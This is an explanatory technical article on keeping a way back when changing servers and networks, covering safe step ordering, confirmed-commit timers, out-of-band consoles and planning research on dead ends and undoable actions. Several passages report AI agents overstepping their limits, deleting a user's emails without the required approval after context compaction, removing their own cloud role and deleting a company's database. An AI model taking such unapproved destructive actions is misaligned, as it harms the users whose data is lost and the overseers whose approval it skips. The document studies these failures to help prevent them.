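Their own program, Snowcap, simulates the network after each command. When a sequence fails, Snowcap removes commands one at a time to find out which ones cause the problem. In one example, removing one session made two routers pass traffic back and forth unless the operator had already added a new session elsewhere. Snowcap then keeps those two commands in the right order and continues searching with the rest. It found safe orders within a few seconds on layouts of 5 to 82 routers. In a trial on six virtual routers, a random order of 15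 commands lost about half of the traffic over 40 seconds. Snowcap's order lost about 2%, but it took 80 seconds because Snowcap waited for the network to settle after each command.

*AllSynth*, a later tool for the same kind of problem, computes every correct order instead of stopping at the first. That would help an agent if one of its planned steps became unavailable partway through the change.

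All of these programs enforce only the requirements the operator writes down. If the operator asks only that customers' traffic keeps flowing, the program may return an order of steps that cuts off the operator's own access. The results also depend on an accurate model of the network, and Schneider and colleagues can't always guarantee that traffic gets through while routers are still adjusting to a command.

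### When no order works without an extra step

Suppose the server could hold only one management address and one firewall rule at a time, and the agent had to replace address A with B and the rule for A with a rule for B. Either order would lock the agent out, because the firewall would block B if the address changed first and block A if the rule changed first. The agent can avoid this with a temporary rule that is in neither the old configuration nor the new one. It first widens the rule to cover both addresses, then changes the address, logs in at B, and narrows the rule to B. The firewall admits more than it should for a few minutes, but the agent keeps a way in.

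*Abstractions for Network Update* (Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues, 2012) describes a network where one filter blocks SSH connections from visitors and another lets all staff traffic through. The operator wants the two filters to swap roles. If the staff filter starts blocking first, staff lose SSH, and if the visitors' filter stops blocking first, visitors gain it. Redirecting the traffic first sends each group to the wrong filter. The operator could avoid these problems by temporarily sending staff traffic through a third filter that blocks nothing.

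Their general solution, which doesn't require anyone to devise a detour, gives each packet a version number when it enters the network. The operator first installs the new rules on the switches in the middle, alongside the old ones. The new rules apply only to packets with the new number. The operator then sets the switches at the edge to stamp incoming packets with that number. The switches therefore process each packet entirely under the old rules or entirely under the new ones. Reitblatt and colleagues proved that any property of packets' paths that holds under both the old and new configurations also holds throughout the change.

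This method, called a two-phase update, applies building before removing to every switch at once, so it also needs room for both versions. In their tests on networks of 48 switches, the worst-affected switch had to hold between 80% and 100% more rules than usual. Sukapuram and Barua, in *Enhanced Algorithms for Consistent Network Updates*, point out that the basic method doesn't specify how to tell when the last packet using the old rules has left, which the operator needs to know before deleting them. It also doesn't specify how to make the update recoverable.

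Smaller steps sometimes help where extra memory isn't available. McClurg and colleagues created jobs in which no order of whole-switch changes was safe, and their tool took up to 153 seconds to show this. When the tool could change individual rules instead of replacing all the rules on a switch together, it found a safe order for jobs of up to 1,000 switches in at most 13 minutes.

Some equipment interrupts traffic during a change, whatever the order of the steps. Snowcap lost 2% of traffic in its trial because the router software closes a session whenever an operator changes a neighbouring router's role. Temporary fixed routes could have carried the traffic during the interruption. Schneider and colleagues leave the operator to choose these routes, because finding ones that would also survive a link failure is a difficult problem in itself.

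## What protects the way back when no order of steps is safe?

If an operator at head office changes the password on the only link to a branch router, they lose the connection whichever end they change first. Restarting a remote server's network service or replacing the only line into a building also cuts the connection. No order of steps keeps the connection open through changes like these, so the operator has to arrange in advance for something else to restore it, such as a timer on the router or a second route that doesn't use the link.

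### A timer on the branch router

To set up a timed automatic reversal on the branch router, the operator saves the current configuration there and starts a ten-minute timer that will restore it. The operator then changes the branch password, which drops the link, and changes the head-office password to match. If the link comes back, the operator logs in to the branch router again, checks that it works and cancels the timer.

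If the operator mistyped the new password at the branch, the link stays down. The operator then puts the old password back on the head-office router and waits. When the ten minutes are up, the branch router restores its own old password and the link returns. Mike, a network engineer posting to an operators' mailing list, recalls typing mistakes that required sending someone to a site hours away, and says a timer like this put an end to those trips.

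### What the NETCONF standard requires

NETCONF is a standard protocol for configuring network devices. Its version of timed reversal is called a confirmed commit, though the change still needs confirming. *RFC 6241 NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011) requires the device to restore the previous configuration if no confirmation arrives within 600 seconds, or within another period that the operator chooses. The device must also restore it if the session that made the change ends for any reason, or the device reboots, before confirmation arrives.

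The session rule quickly restores the old configuration after an accident, but it causes trouble on the branch router, where the change is bound to end the session. When the router detects that the session has ended, it restores the old password, perhaps just after the operator has set the new one at head office. The "persist" option avoids this. The operator attaches a token, ideally a random string, and the device keeps the change until the deadline even if the session drops. Anyone who opens a new session and supplies the token can confirm or cancel the change. Without "persist", the confirmation has to come over the original session.

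A 2019 correction listed in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* relaxes the reboot rule. If the operator used "persist", the device may keep the change pending after a reboot instead of reverting it. Since the standard allows either, an agent has to find out how its device behaves.

### Similar commands on other systems

Juniper's router software, Junos, offers the same protection through the command "commit confirmed", and Ubuntu's network configuration tool, Netplan, offers it through "netplan try". On other Linux servers, an administrator can build a timer with "at", a program that runs a command at a set time. *How to Configure a Firewall Without Locking Yourself Out*, a guide from the hosting firm Ahosting, describes scheduling a command to clear the firewall five minutes later, changing the rules, and deleting the scheduled job if everything works.

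| Method | Default deadline | How the operator keeps the change |
|---|---|---|
| NETCONF confirmed commit | 600 seconds | Commit again on the same session, or on any session with the token if "persist" is set |
| Junos "commit confirmed" | 10 minutes | Run "commit" or "commit check" |
| "netplan try" | 120 seconds | Press Enter or send the program a signal |
| Scheduled job | None; the operator picks a time | Delete the job |

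Small differences between these tools could easily mislead an agent. The timeout is in minutes on the Junos command line but in seconds in NETCONF, so an agent that types "commit confirmed 300" expecting five minutes gets five hours. "Commit check" normally just looks for errors, but during the waiting period it makes the change permanent, according to Juniper's *Commit the Configuration*. An agent that runs it as a precaution therefore confirms a change it hasn't tested.

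Ahosting's scheduled command deletes every firewall rule and accepts all incoming traffic, which lets the administrator back in but doesn't restore the server's earlier state. If an agent makes a good change and forgets to cancel the command, the server loses its firewall five minutes later. It is safer to save the current rules to a file and schedule a command that reloads them.

### Four conditions for a working timer

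The timer has to run on the target. If the agent plans to wait five minutes and then send the undo command itself, it has no protection, because the change may have cut the connection that command needs. Laravel Forge, a service that manages customers' servers over SSH, has this problem. Laravel's *Networks* explains that if someone deletes a server's SSH firewall rule, Forge can't connect to put it back. The customer then has to get in through the hosting provider.

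The reversal also must not depend on anything the change can break. A branch router can't fetch a saved configuration from a file server at head office when its link is down. In a less obvious case, a Netplan user removed an IP address from a server, ran "netplan try" and lost the SSH connection, which should have returned after two minutes but didn't. The Launchpad bug report *Try does not recover network* traces the failure to two faults. One was that, on machines using a program called NetworkManager, the reversal restarted that program, which then rebuilt its settings from the new, unconfirmed configuration.

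The deadline has to be longer than the reconnection test. Netplan's manual warns that some networks take more than a minute to settle after a change. Suppose a network takes 70 seconds to settle, the agent's first two login attempts then time out after 30 seconds each, and the third succeeds at once. If the model needs another 20 seconds to read the result and confirm, the total is 150 seconds. Netplan's default deadline is 120 seconds, so it will already have reverted a good change. Waiting for a person's approval would take even longer. But with a longer deadline, a bad change cuts people off for longer.

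Default deadlines also vary within a single product. IP Infusion's *Commit Rollback* lists 300 seconds for the company's network operating system, OcNOS, while its *Transactions* lists 600 seconds over NETCONF. An agent should therefore always set the deadline itself.

Finally, somebody must test the reversal before it is needed. Netplan's other fault was that it restored the old settings files with the wrong group ownership, so the service that should have loaded them ignored them. Hershberger (2025), in *Try does not recover network*, found that a machine switched from an automatically assigned address to a fixed one kept the fixed address after the supposed reversal. The developers wrote a fix, and an agent can repeat their test on a spare machine. The test makes the same switch with a three-second deadline, lets the deadline pass and checks that the machine has an automatically assigned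 address again.

### When a reboot brings the fault back

A reboot loads the configuration stored for start-up, so it undoes a change only if nobody has saved that change there. Ahosting's guide notes that firewall rules entered directly with iptables, a Linux firewall tool, disappear at a reboot, and it advises saving them only after they have proved to work, so that a reboot can still undo them. The help text for the router system VyOS, quoted in *Commit rollback by timeout*, gives "rollback/reboot" as the response if a change isn't confirmed in time. Where that response is a reboot, an agent that saves the new configuration before confirming it loses this protection.

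*How I almost lost access to the Oracle Cloud server* (2025) describes a lockout that a restart didn't fix because the bad setting was already saved. While setting up a network tunnel, the server's owner accidentally routed all of the server's traffic through a closed port, and the SSH connection dropped at once. The owner restarted the server from Oracle's control panel, but had earlier set the tunnel to start automatically, so the fault returned.

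Oracle's web console worked, but it required a password, and the owner had only logged in with a key. A remote screen showed the server starting but gave no way to change how it started. Oracle's "Run command" feature, which passes commands to a running server, returned only a warning that it had received no response. The owner also failed to attach the server's disk to another machine.

The owner finally got in through a second server on the same private network. The tunnel had taken over traffic to the outside world but evidently not traffic between machines on that network. Getting in this way took two attempts because the first rescue server also had no known password. The owner then turned off the tunnel and stopped it from starting automatically.

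Remote power control, which *InfraBench* includes among its tasks, can restart a machine that no longer responds to commands. The machine still loads its stored configuration when it restarts, so this wouldn't have fixed this server either.

### Consoles, emergency accounts and separate backups

An out-of-band console gives operators a way back in when a timer fails or nobody set one. On the mailing list of NANOG, a North American network operators' group, an engineer recalls that a colleague committed a bad change and left, and another colleague had to undo it through one. The owner of the Oracle server also had a console, but no password for it. Ahosting recommends finding the console and logging in to it "on an ordinary afternoon", before anything goes wrong.

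If an agent removes its own role from a cloud account, the way back is an emergency account, such as one of the two permanently active administrator accounts that Microsoft recommends. A server console doesn't help in this case. The agent's change must not affect the emergency account. If an agent tightens the sign-in rules for all users, including the emergency accounts, one mistake locks everyone out. A person should hold the password, because an agent that can use an emergency account can also break it. Recovery then depends on reaching that person, possibly at night.

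Recovering deleted data requires a copy stored under credentials the agent lacks, as Baude had in Dropbox, because neither a timer nor a console can bring the data back. If the agent needs to make backups itself, its credentials can allow it to add new copies but not to delete, overwrite or expire old ones. Keeping the copies in a separate cloud account also protects them if the agent deletes the whole project. If the backups are encrypted, the key needs the same protection, because nobody can decrypt them if the only key was on a server the agent wiped.

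### Testing whether the second channel depends on the first

Rogers had a management network that was meant to be separate, but it ran over the core network that failed. Smaller systems can have the same hidden dependency. The console's web page may require a company login service that runs on the broken server. The administrator may need the company's name servers to find the console's address, or a phone on the failed network to receive a login code. The console password may be in a password manager on the unreachable machine. Oracle's "Run command", which looks like a separate route, probably failed because the software that receives the commands on the server needs a working network connection.

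To test whether the second channel works without the first, the operator has to turn the first one off, because on a normal day everything the second might depend on is working. During a maintenance window, they can set a timer on a spare server to restore its network connection, disconnect the server, and try to get in through the console from an outside connection. The test should include every step of a real emergency: finding the address, fetching the password, passing the login check and running a harmless command that needs root privileges. To check for wider dependencies, the operator can repeat the test without the office network, the company login service or the usual name servers.

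Backups need a different test, in which someone uses the agent's credentials to try to delete a disposable backup. The storage service should block the deletion. Someone else then restores a real backup without using the agent's credentials or the original server.

### What changes when an agent holds the timer

An agent can confirm a change from its old session even if the change has blocked new logins. Pressing Enter at Netplan's prompt proves only that the old connection still works, so the agent should test a new login first, just as it should before removing address A. NETCONF's "persist" option lets the agent confirm from the new session. Otherwise, it has to go back to the old one to confirm.

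A long-running agent can also lose track of a pending timer during compaction. When the agent's history nears the limit of what the model can process at once, the software running the agent replaces that history with a summary, which may leave out the timer. Willison quotes Summer Yue, whose agent was supposed to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. It lost that instruction during compaction and began clearing the inbox.

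Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, ran a similar test 100 times with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted an email before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell to 13, so the agent did not always follow the rule even when it was in context.

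Summaries seem to lose this kind of instruction more than others. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that the summaries dropped 6.2% of users' requirements for what to build and 35.9% of their instructions about how to work. An agent can often work out what it was building by rereading its files, but instructions about how to work may exist only in the conversation.

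Neither study tested deadlines, but "confirm by 14:10, and only after a new login" is an instruction about how to work. An agent that forgets the deadline lets a good change revert, and may carry on as if the change were still in place. Forgetting the login requirement is more dangerous, because the agent may then confirm a change that has locked everyone out. Wang and colleagues kept over 90% of instructions about how to work by storing them separately from the summary, while ordinary summaries kept 17% on average.

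For a pending change, the agent can write the deadline, the test and any NETCONF token to a file before it starts. It can also query the target with the Junos command "show system commit", which displays the minutes left before a rollback, or with "atq", which lists the jobs scheduled with "at". Management software can handle part of this tracking. Juniper's network management platform uses confirmed commit by default for every change on devices that support it, according to Juniper's *Confirmed-commit from Junos Space Network Management Platform*.

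An agent that restarts the machine it runs on may also stop its own timer. According to OpenClaw's *Restart recovery*, when OpenClaw, a program for running agents, restarts during a task, the conversation survives and the agent receives a message asking it to inspect the current state and continue. Its terminal sessions end, and background processes may be lost. A countdown started in one of those terminals would end too, so the timer has to belong to a separate service, such as the one behind "at". When the agent comes back, it should first check whether the reversal has already run.

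### When the timer undoes a good change

The engineer on the NANOG list gives himself five minutes to confirm a change on Junos and sets a kitchen timer for three, because otherwise he forgets. He complains that Junos beeps only after it has discarded his changes. DeLong (2022), in *junos config commit question*, replies that the command "rollback 1" gets them back. When a timer undoes a good configuration change, having to reapply it is usually the worst that happens, because the operator still has a working channel. A bad change that stays in place may leave no channel at all.

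On a shared device, a reversal may also wipe out changes that a colleague made while the timer was running. Enns strongly recommends locking the configuration first. But a NETCONF device releases a session's locks when the session closes, so a lock may not last through a change that cuts the connection. For such a change, the agent's owner has to ask colleagues to leave the device alone until the agent has confirmed it.

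The risk is greater during a migration. Suppose an agent moves a shop to a new database server by changing a network setting, and sets a timer to undo the change after ten minutes. Orders go into the new database until the timer returns the shop to the old one, which has none of those orders. New orders then go into the old database, and someone has to merge the two by hand.

The agent could keep postponing the deadline. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* explains that a program can do this indefinitely by repeating the confirmed commit before time runs out, which starts a new countdown. The agent should renew the timer only after a new login succeeds, since renewing it over an old session can keep a lockout in place. It is better to split the job so that the agent changes the network settings under a timer, tests a new login and confirms,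 all before the first order goes to the new database. The timer then covers only settings that it can restore exactly, and can't fire once the data has started to move.

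## How can a planner tell in advance that a step has no way back?

Setting a timer or testing a console before every command would make an agent very slow, so it helps to know in advance which steps could cut off the way back. Researchers in automated planning have worked on this problem for decades. Their programs, called planners, search for a sequence of actions that takes a system from one state to another. A planner works on a written model of the system, so it can try a step and look for a way back before anyone touches the real server.

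### The server as a planning task

Many planners use STRIPS, a notation that Fikes and Nilsson introduced in 1971. In STRIPS, a state is a set of facts, and any fact outside the set is false. Each action has preconditions, which must all be true before an agent can take it, a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. A planning task consists of the available actions, a starting state and a goal, which is a list of facts that must be true at the end. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001) writes the result of taking action *a* in state *s* as (*s* ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*), which means adding the new facts to the old ones and then removing the deleted ones.

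Moving administrators' logins from address A to address B involves two addresses and a firewall rule for each. Each of these four settings is either present or gone. STRIPS preconditions and goals can list only facts that are true, so "A's rule is gone" has to be a separate fact. Every command also needs a complete path to the server, either address A with its rule or address B with its rule. Preconditions can't contain "or", so the person writing the model has to include each action twice, once for each path. The table shows the actions that affect A's rule.

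| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A's rule, sent through A | address A, A's rule | A's rule is gone | A's rule |
| Remove A's rule, sent through B | address B, B's rule, A's rule | A's rule is gone | A's rule |
| Restore A's rule, sent through A | address A, A's rule, A's rule is gone | A's rule | A's rule is gone |
| Restore A's rule, sent through B | address B, B's rule, A's rule is gone | A's rule | A's rule is gone |

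Once A's rule is gone, the agent can restore it only through B, because using A requires the rule to be present.

The model treats every command as a new login, so it leaves out any old session that might survive. Seven of the server's 16 possible states contain a complete path. In the other nine, the agent can't take any action, and none is the goal, so they are all dead ends. The agent can reach only eight of them. The ninth has no addresses and no rules, and the agent would lose its connection before it could remove the last setting. Hoffmann and Nebel count only reachable states as dead ends, so by their definition there are eight.

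The agent can remove A's rule in five of the seven states that have a complete path. In two of them, B works, so the agent can put the rule back through B. In the other three, B lacks its address, its rule or both, so the agent cuts itself off. The command is the same in all five states, so a planner can't label it safe or dangerous without checking the rest of the server.

### A quick test for dead ends

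A planner can check 16 states one by one, but a system with 40 such settings has more than a trillion. FF, Hoffmann and Nebel's planner, simplifies the task by ignoring everything that actions delete, so a fact stays true once it has become true. The planner keeps adding facts until the goal appears or there is nothing left to add, which takes a manageable amount of time even for large tasks. FF uses the length of the simplified plan to estimate how far away the goal is. If the simplified task has no solution, the real task has none either, and the planner can discard the state.

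This test detects a step that cuts the agent's channel to the server. Suppose the agent starts by removing A's rule. The server still has address A, but neither address has a rule, so the agent can't send any command. Even with deletions ignored, no action can run to add the missing facts, so the planner rejects the step without searching further.

Hoffmann (2005), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, sorts planning tasks into four classes according to their dead ends.

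| Class | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undirected | A single action reverses any step | The server, if the agent also has a console that always works |
| Harmless | Some steps have no direct reverse, but the goal stays within reach | Deleting a log file that the job doesn't need |
| Recognised | There are dead ends, and the quick test catches all of them | The server without a console |
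| Unrecognised | The quick test misses at least one dead end | The two disks described below |

Hoffmann examined 30 benchmark domains, which are families of standard test problems such as stacking blocks or delivering parcels, and showed that 24 had no unrecognised dead ends. The proportion could be quite different for live systems, because 13 of the domains are about transporting things and researchers had simplified all 30.

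No known method finds every dead end quickly. Hoffmann and Nebel proved that deciding whether a planning task contains any is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Nobody has a fast method for all such problems. The proof adds a reset action to any planning task, so that the agent can return the system to its starting state from anywhere. If the original task has a solution, the new one has no dead ends, because the agent can always reset and follow that solution. If the original has no solution, every state in the new task is a dead end. A fast test for dead ends would therefore also be a fast test for whether a plan exists, which was already known to be PSPACE-complete.

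### A dead end that the quick test misses

Suppose an agent is preparing to migrate a database and has to store three things: an archive of the logs, a snapshot of the database and the migrated copy. The server has two free disks, each with room for one of the three items, and the agent isn't allowed to delete anything. The logs could also go to a remote store, but that takes two actions because the agent has to connect first. The snapshot and the migrated copy are too big to upload. The agent can finish in four actions by sending the logs to the remote store and putting the snapshot and the migrated copy on separate disks.

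At the start, FF's estimate is three actions, because a disk stays free in the simplified task however often the agent fills it. If the agent archives the logs on one of the disks, the estimate falls to two, so the step looks like progress. But the one disk still free now has to hold both the snapshot and the migrated copy. The estimate becomes infinite only after the agent has filled that disk too. By then, the agent has either a snapshot and no room for the migration, or a migrated copy and no snapshot to return to.

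For every benchmark domain that had unrecognised dead ends, Hoffmann constructed tasks in which a planner could explore any number of hopeless states before its estimate showed that the goal was out of reach. When FF's first search gets stuck, it starts over with a slower search that considers all the alternatives. An agent can't start over once it has written to the disks, so it should have a complete plan before it takes the first step. Many language-model agents instead choose each command after seeing the result of the last one.

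### Commands that may fail

STRIPS assumes that every action has one known result. On a real server, a restart of the SSH service may work or may leave the service down, and the agent finds out only afterwards. Hofmann and Geffner (2024), in *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains*, give an algorithm for finding dead ends in tasks like this. It builds up a list of dead ends, which is empty at first, by repeating two steps:

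1. In every state that is not on the list, discard any action that might lead to a state on the list.
2. Add to the list every state from which the remaining actions offer no path to the goal.

The algorithm stops when a round adds nothing to the list. Hofmann and Geffner proved that the list then contains all the dead ends and nothing else.

Suppose an agent has written new settings for the SSH service and kept a copy of the old ones. The service won't read the new settings until it restarts. The agent has no console, but it can set a timer that restores the old settings from the copy and restarts the service. The goal is the state "done", in which SSH runs on the new settings.

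| State | What the agent can do | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | Restart SSH | Done, or locked out |
| Ready | Set the timer | Timer set |
| Ready | Delete the saved copy | No copy |
| No copy | Restart SSH | Done, or locked out |
| Timer set | Restart SSH | Done, or waiting for the timer |
| Waiting for the timer | Let it run out, then rewrite the new settings | Ready |
| Locked out | Nothing | none |

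In the first round, the list is empty, so the algorithm discards no actions. It then adds "locked out", which has no path to the goal. In the second round, it discards the restart in "ready" and in "no copy", since either restart might lead to a lockout. The agent has no actions left in "no copy", so that state joins the list. In the third round, the algorithm discards the deletion of the saved copy, finds no more dead ends and stops. The only plan left is to set the timer and then restart SSH.

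An agent could easily overlook the "no copy" state, because SSH is still running and a lucky restart would finish the job. But by deleting one small file, the agent has lost its only safe way to restart the service.

Hofmann and Geffner assume that an agent that keeps repeating an action will eventually get each of its possible results. That is reasonable for a network that occasionally drops a packet, but wrong for a settings file with a typo, which makes the service fail every time. An agent that relied on this assumption could repeat the same cycle for ever, setting the timer, restarting SSH and waiting, unless it changed the file between attempts.

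The algorithm also has to go through every state, which isn't practical for a large system. Hofmann and Geffner ran it on small tasks and had a program learn general rules from the results. In one of their domains, an acrobat can jump along a beam to save time but may fall, break a leg and be unable to move. The learned rules forbid any action that might leave the acrobat on the ground with a broken leg. With rules of this type, they solved every test problem in seven of 12 domains.

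Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2024), in *PRP Rebooted*, have another way to avoid going through every state. When their planner runs into a dead end, it works out which facts caused it and forbids the action that led there wherever those facts hold. On the example server, two such prohibitions would be enough for A's firewall rule. One forbids removing it while address B is missing, and the other forbids removing it while B's rule is missing. Together they cover all three states in which removing A's rule cuts the agent off. The planner did better than four leading competitors in 17 of 18 domains.

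### Can the agent undo this action?

A state with no dead ends ahead may still offer no way back to where the agent started. Operators often want one, for example when a customer might cancel the job halfway through. In *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, Daum, Torralba and colleagues (2016) call an action undoable if, whenever the agent takes it, some sequence of actions leads back to exactly the state before. The sequence may differ from one state to another. If the goal is still reachable, only an action that isn't undoable can lead to a dead end. Daum and colleagues mention a planner for an autonomous spacecraft that could use such actions only to repair failures.

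Planning researchers call an action invertible if a single opposite action always reverses it. These actions are the easiest to check, because a planner needs only the listed preconditions and effects. The action must add only facts that were false before and delete only facts that were true. Another action must have exactly the opposite effects, and its preconditions must be certain to hold after the first action.

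"Remove A's rule" passes this test when the agent sends it through B. The opposite action needs address B, B's rule and the absence of A's rule, and all three are certain. The same command sent through A fails because its preconditions don't guarantee that B works. If the agent uses only invertible actions, it has to finish both of B's settings before it removes either of A's, which leaves only the four safe orders out of 24.

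Some actions can be undone, but only in several steps. In one benchmark domain, a plane uses fuel when it flies from one city to another, so undoing the flight means refuelling, flying back and refuelling again. In another, switching off a satellite's instrument is hard to undo because switching it on again wipes its calibration. The satellite then has to turn towards a calibration target, and how it gets there depends on which way it was pointing.

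An agent that writes its rollback script before it acts needs a stricter kind of reversibility, because a fixed script can't adapt to the state it finds. In *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) distinguish actions that one reverse plan can undo in every state from actions that may need different plans in different states. One script works everywhere only if the action and the script both involve only settings that the action's preconditions already fix. Sending "remove A's rule" through B meets this condition, but switching off the satellite doesn't. Morak and colleagues also show that no program can always determine whether a general type of action, such as "remove any address", is reversible. Once the set of objects is fixed, a program can determine this, though the problem is still very hard.

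Daum and colleagues also prove that a task is reversible, meaning that the agent can return to the starting state from every state it can reach, exactly when every action is undoable. If every action is undoable, the agent can get back to the start by undoing its actions one at a time, latest first. Conversely, if the agent can always get back to the start, it can undo any action by going back there and repeating the steps that came before that action. A planner can therefore check actions one at a time, and finding one that can't be undone is enough to show that the task isn't reversible.

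### A state at least as good

Operators rarely need to restore the exact state they had. If someone stops a rented machine and starts it again, it may have a new temporary address, which is often fine. Daum and colleagues call an action rectifiable if the agent can always get back to a state in which everything that was true before is true again, even if other facts have also become true. They consider this property more useful in practice than being able to restore the exact state.

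Extra facts are harmless only if the model also lists what must stay absent. Suppose a model lists the traffic a firewall allows but not the traffic it blocks. An agent could then respond to a lost login rule by opening the firewall to everyone, as the hosting firm Ahosting's scheduled command does. All the old connections would work again, so the planner would count the result as at least as good as the original state. It can reject this repair only if "port 3306 is closed" is a fact the agent has to restore.

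### Checking 35 Amazon cloud operations

Weber, Wada and colleagues (2012) tested these ideas on Amazon's cloud, AWS, where they had found it annoying to clean up after their own tests while developing a product. Their system, described in *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning*, lets an administrator record a checkpoint and later ask for a rollback to it. A planner then searches for a sequence of AWS calls that leads from the current state back to the checkpoint.

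Undoing the administrator's steps in reverse order doesn't always work on AWS. A customer can set a rule that keeps a certain number of machines running. Weber and colleagues point out that if the rule has started extra machines, shutting them down achieves nothing because the rule starts new ones. The rollback has to change the rule first.

Deletions need different treatment because no AWS call brings back a deleted disk. Weber and colleagues put their own software between the administrator and AWS. When the administrator deletes something, the software marks it as deleted but doesn't actually delete it until the administrator commits the changes. Until then, the planner can undo a mistaken termination by unmarking the machine, starting it and reconnecting its public address.

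A year later, the group published a check to run before changing a system. In *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations* (2013), Weber, Wada and colleagues explain that a positive result formally guarantees that any sequence of the checked operations can be undone. If the result is negative, the checker identifies which operations are at fault and why. For each operation, it works out the possible results from the states in which an administrator could use it. A planner then looks for a way back from each result, and if it fails to find one for any of them, the operation isn't undoable. Weber and colleagues report that checking 35 operations took 11 seconds and involved solving 1,330 small planning problems.

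Daum and colleagues later ran the same checker, which took about three seconds of planning time. It correctly classified 34 of the operations as reversible and one as irreversible. The irreversible one creates an autoscaling group, a set of machines that grows and shrinks with demand. It turned out to be rectifiable, meaning an administrator can get back everything that was there before, but not the exact old state.

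The checker had two weaknesses, although neither affected this result. To save time, it looked at only some of the states in which an administrator could use an operation, so it could have missed an operation that wasn't undoable. People also had to supply facts that AWS's rules imply, such as that a stopped machine has no public address. Without these facts, the checker wrongly reported that some operations were not undoable.

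Daum and colleagues' own method fixes both problems. After "remove A's rule" is sent through A, address A must be present and its rule must be gone. The method starts from these facts. The preconditions don't mention address B or its rule, so each may be present or absent, which gives four combinations. The undo plan may check which combination applies and act accordingly, but it has to succeed in all four and leave B's settings as they were. No plan succeeds when B is incomplete, so the action isn't undoable. A planner can often reason about all the combinations together, without listing them. On the AWS model, this method took 15.3 seconds, classified all 35 operations correctly and worked out the implied facts automatically. The guarantee justifies the extra twelve seconds, particularly since the results remain valid until someone changes the model.

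### What the guarantee leaves out

The good result for AWS depends partly on how Weber and colleagues built their model. They removed unrecoverable failures before running the check and left out some properties that they didn't need to restore, such as a machine's creation time. Leaving out a property can change the result. Wada and Weber (2016), in *Checking Undoability of an API-Controlled Computing System*, a patent for the checker, explain that a user who terminates a machine can launch another from the same image, but can't get back the first machine's public name if another customer has taken it. Whether "terminate" is undoable therefore depends on whether anything relies on that name.

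The model covers machines, disks, snapshots, addresses, security groups, autoscaling groups and labels. It doesn't cover what is on the disks or running inside the machines, which Weber and colleagues left for future work. It also leaves out permissions. An agent that removed its own role, as Chittimalla did, could no longer make any of the calls in an undo plan, and the checker could not detect this. Deletions are safe only when they go through the group's software, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database called the hosting company's interface directly.

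### Results on 35 benchmark domains

Daum and colleagues also tried their method on 35 benchmark domains, this time checking whether actions were rectifiable. In nine domains, a simple one-step test was enough for every action. The full method found longer undo plans in four others. In 17 it proved that many actions weren't rectifiable, though in 11 of those 17 its success varied with the action and the size of the task. It added little or nothing to the one-step test in another four, and the tasks in the last domain were too large for the planner to read.

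When the planner found an undo plan, it usually did so in less than a second, though it took more than four minutes for the satellite. Nearly all the proofs that an action could not be undone came from the shortcut of ignoring deletions, and only 1% needed a real search. Some of the negative answers were too pessimistic because the planner had considered states that could never occur. In one domain, it reported that many actions could not be undone when all of them could. An agent that relied on these answers would refuse some safe steps, which is better than taking dangerous ones.

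The method did worst on actions that can be undone in some states but not in others, such as removing A's rule. For these, Daum and colleagues let the undo plan include a "give up" action with a heavy penalty, so that the best-scoring plan gives up only where there is no way back. On the server, this plan would restore A's rule through B if B is complete and give up otherwise. With the penalty set high enough to guarantee a correct answer, the search took too long. With a low penalty, it found partial plans for only five kinds of action, and most of these plans worked in half of the cases. Daum and colleagues consider finding such plans the most important remaining problem, since administrators would probably find this check the most useful.

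### If the model leaves out the channel

All of these methods can give a definite but wrong answer if the model lacks a precondition. Suppose someone models the example server but forgets that commands have to reach it. In that model, every setting can be switched on and off at will, so the task moves from the "recognised" class to the "undirected" class, which has no dead ends, and all 24 orders look safe. If someone asks how to undo the removal of A's rule, the planner offers a one-step plan to put it back, which an agent that can no longer log in can't carry out.

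Besides the addresses and rules, the model must include facts about every other part of the control channel that the job might affect, such as whether the SSH service listens on B. Cloud customers can't see all of this. *Rollback Mechanisms for Cloud Management APIs Using AI Planning*, a later paper on the same problem, notes that customers have only limited visibility into the provider's systems and indirect control over them.

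An agent administering a server usually works from manuals and command output, not a list of preconditions. Several recent projects therefore have language models write the planning model, generally in PDDL, a standard language for describing planning tasks. *SPAR* (2025) does this for flying robots, working from descriptions of actions that may be incomplete. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026), the language model has to guess any missing information. If the plan turns out to be wrong, the language model uses the results of carrying it out to revise its planning model.

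*PSALM-V* (2025) also learns from failure. It tries a plan and uses the error messages to work out which preconditions it missed. This is reasonable in a simulator, and it did better than the other methods in the paper's own tests. On a live server, an agent would have to lock itself out to learn that A's rule was a precondition. Even then it might not learn much, because a lost connection produces a timeout with no explanation.

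Learning from somebody else's lockout is safer. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) has language models propose repairs to a flawed planning model, each of which adds or removes one precondition or effect. In one version of the test, the language models also receive action sequences that should fail at a particular step. A record of a past lockout could supply such a sequence. For example, it might show that the agent removed A's rule and then could not send "allow B". If the planning model permits "allow B" at that point, a precondition must be missing.

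The rules of that test would make this repair difficult, because the language model may not introduce new kinds of fact, and a new precondition may mention only objects that the action already involves. "Allow B" doesn't involve A, so the language model couldn't make it depend on A's rule. It also couldn't write "A works or B works" as a single precondition. Somebody has to include the channel in the planning model from the start and write each action once for every path.

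Even with a correct model, an agent has to notice when it is stuck or about to be. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gives agents tools for looking up the available actions and the current state, and has them take one action at a time. An agent can declare that the goal is impossible, and a single invalid action ends the attempt. In one version, a second language model reviews each action before it takes effect. A live server offers less help because it provides no complete list of facts and will carry out a valid command that leads to a dead end.

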